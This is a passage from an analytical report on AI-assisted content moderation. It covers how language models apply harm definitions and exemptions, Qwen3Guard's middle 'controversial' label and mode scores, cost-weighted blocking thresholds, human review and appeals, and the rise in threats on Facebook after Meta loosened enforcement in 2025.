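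Among the general-purpose models, extra definitions corrected more of Gemma 2's labels than they made wrong, but generally did the opposite for Llama 3. The models also repeated the definitions' vocabulary whichever label they gave. "Reclamatory", a word from the prompt, was the most distinctive word in their explanations for labelling uses of the anti-Black slur hostile. So an explanation that cites an exemption is poor evidence that the model understood it.

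The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models because the human annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, while the basic prompt left this out. The same words can be affectionate or abusive depending on who says them, and no definition can settle which they are if the text doesn't show whether the author belongs to the group.

Better wording can achieve less when an exemption depends on information outside the text. The text often shows that a reporter is quoting a threat or that a patient is asking about a wound, so a model has a fair chance of applying exemptions for news and medicine correctly. An exemption for reclaimed slurs also requires information about the speaker and the audience. Chance and Chang recommend sending such cases to human reviewers and involving the communities concerned in writing the policy.

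### A middle label and separate thresholds

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", between "safe" and "unsafe". An operator can treat controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). To create the label, the engineers trained pairs of models on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that one model in each pair flagged texts more readily. They labelled a text "controversial" if the two models disagreed about it. The label therefore marks texts near the models' boundary between safe and unsafe, which may not be the texts that people find controversial.

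The best mode depends on whose definition of harm the operator wants to follow. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives F1 scores on seven English sets of prompts. The largest version scored 81.3 in loose mode and 68.8 in strict mode on OpenAI's set, but 76.0 and 91.4 on the Aegis set. The report's average of 90.0 uses the better mode for each set. With one mode throughout, the average would be about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of a rival model, PolyGuard. An operator can choose the better mode for its own texts only by testing both on texts it has labelled.

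A middle label is most useful if it leads to a different action. A platform could remove unsafe posts automatically and send controversial ones to a person. In loose mode, all posts labeled controversial pass, including any real threats that the model could not confidently label unsafe.

Separate thresholds let an operator weigh mistakes differently for each category. Suppose a score *p* is the probability that a text is harmful, a missed harmful text has cost *m*, and a wrongful block has cost *w*. Blocking is worthwhile if the expected cost of passing the text exceeds the expected cost of blocking it:

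*pm* > (1 − *p*)*w*, or *p* > *w* / (*w* + *m*)

If missing a death threat is nine times as bad as blocking a harmless post, the threshold for blocking is 0.1. If the two mistakes are equally bad, as they might be for insults, it is 0.5. The formula fails for scores that measure a text's subject, such as Google's firearms score, because a gun club's newsletter could score as high as a threat to shoot someone.

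### Human review, appeals and error rates

Human reviewers can use context that a filter lacks, but they disagree with each other. The two annotators for ModerationBench initially disagreed on 31 of the 1,000 random posts and 163 of the 1,000 posts that Bluesky had moderated. Most disagreements concerned rudeness, intolerance or threats. Review is therefore least consistent on the posts for which platforms most need it, though a second reviewer can catch obvious mistakes.

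Appeals help only users who know about them and file them. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, recall that EFF called in 2020 for automated moderation to be transparent and easy to appeal. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) describes a programme that lets users clear a first, less serious penalty by taking a short course. Nearly half of the respondents said they hadn't known the rule they broke, so clearer rules might prevent some disputes. An appeal can't help a user whose lawful post falls within a broad definition, unless the reviewer is allowed to question the rule itself.

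Published error rates put pressure on companies to improve, but they are easy to misread. If a platform halves its removals and the share that are wrong falls from 15% to 7.5%, wrongful removals fall by 75%, because both the total and the error rate have halved. But the platform also now leaves up half of the posts it would previously have removed, and the error rate doesn't show how many of those are harmful.

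### The case for broad definitions

**Young audiences** are the strongest reason for broad definitions. A description of a killing may suit a newspaper but not an app for eight-year-olds. When Meta relaxed its enforcement for adults in 2025, it continued to hide bullying and some other harmful content from teenagers without waiting for reports. Hiding a post from children under a broad category does less damage than deleting it for everyone. But teenagers also need political and medical information, as the school filters in Missouri and Connecticut showed.

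**Coded threats** are a weaker reason for a broad definition. A rule against explicit threats would miss "you won't get home", and Hartmann and colleagues found that coded hatred often escapes commercial filters. But people who write in code avoid obvious words, so a ban on the subject of weapons would miss their threats too. A definition that includes threats "by implication" addresses the problem more directly, although it leaves more to the judgment of the model or moderator.

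**Disguise** is harder to deal with. Someone could present a bomb recipe as news or a call for murder as political commentary, and models that apply exceptions too readily would let it through. A platform can refuse any exemption for the most dangerous material, as YouTube does for instructions on making guns. This makes sense for detailed instructions, which work just as well inside a news report, but much less sense for a neutral reference to a shooting.

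Legal liability also encourages broad definitions. If a regulator can fine a company for leaving illegal posts up, but nobody can penalise it for removing lawful ones, the company does best by lowering its threshold for removing posts. This may be rational for the business and still bad for the public, because users bear most of the harm from wrongful blocks.

Short definitions also cost less to use. Majumdar and colleagues paid about $17 to run GPT-5.6 Terra on all 4,000 posts with short definitions, and about $63 with the full policy. At those rates, a million posts would cost about $4,250 with short definitions and $15,700 with the full policy. The difference was smaller for Gemini, which cost about $26 and $41. A small website might reasonably choose the short definitions, but adding a few well-chosen exemptions would take far fewer words than using Bluesky's full policy.

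### What happened after Meta loosened its rules

In January 2025 Meta loosened its restrictions on hateful speech and announced that it would stop using independent fact-checkers. It also changed how it enforced its remaining rules. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta now looks proactively for illegal and very serious violations and relies more on user reports for the rest. It turned off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others, and required more than one review before some removals.

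Meta had reason to act because in December 2024 it was removing millions of items a day and estimated that one or two in every ten removals were mistakes. By the end of March 2025 it had halved its mistakes in the United States, and by August it reported a fall of more than 75%.

Meta also publishes "prevalence", an estimate of the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. It reported little change for most categories. The main exception was violent and graphic content on Facebook:

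| Period | Prevalence | Meta's main explanation |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | None given |
| First quarter of 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Increased | Changes to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Changes in reviewer training and labelling |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to proactive detection |
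| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The figure roughly tripled in 18 months. Meta itself attributed part of the early rise to its efforts to reduce mistakes, which is good evidence that reducing wrongful removals also let more disturbing content through. The later figures are harder to compare because Meta changed how reviewers label the samples. The category mostly covers disturbing content, so the figures do not show whether threats became more common.

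Independent researchers found much larger increases in abuse of politicians. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which campaigns for stricter moderation, studied nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). It compared the six months before Meta's changes with the six months after. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* gives the counts:

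| Type of comment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 |
| Targeted hate | 6,900 | Over 30,000 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 |

These are raw counts, so part of the increase could reflect more comments overall. For comment volume to explain the whole rise in threats, about 6.5 million of the eight million comments would have to come from the later period, which seems unlikely. A new president also took office in the same month, which changed the political situation.

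The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, found a similar pattern. JNS reports that antisemitic comments to the 30 Jewish members of Congress rose from an average of 6.5 a day before 4 February 2025 to 29.9 a day afterwards. The ADL described this as a 500% increase, but the averages give an increase of about 360%. The rise came almost a month after Meta's announcement, so other events may have contributed.

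Meta's figures and the independent ones can both be right, because a few thousand threats against politicians would barely affect a global average of all views. Prevalence is also a flawed measure of narrower rules, because content that a new rule permits no longer counts as a violation. SMEX warned that small rises in Meta's figures could therefore hide larger increases in harmful content.

The increase in threats is weak evidence against narrower definitions. Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026) links it to Meta's reduced use of automated systems to enforce its rules, and CCDH also blames reduced proactive enforcement. A conduct-based definition would still cover explicit calls to murder a politician, but Meta can't remove them if nobody looks for them. The increase in hateful comments is harder to interpret because Meta changed both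 its rules and its enforcement for such comments. To separate the two effects, Meta could ask reviewers to apply the old and new definitions to the same random sample of posts, then publish how many harmful posts only the old definition would have caught.
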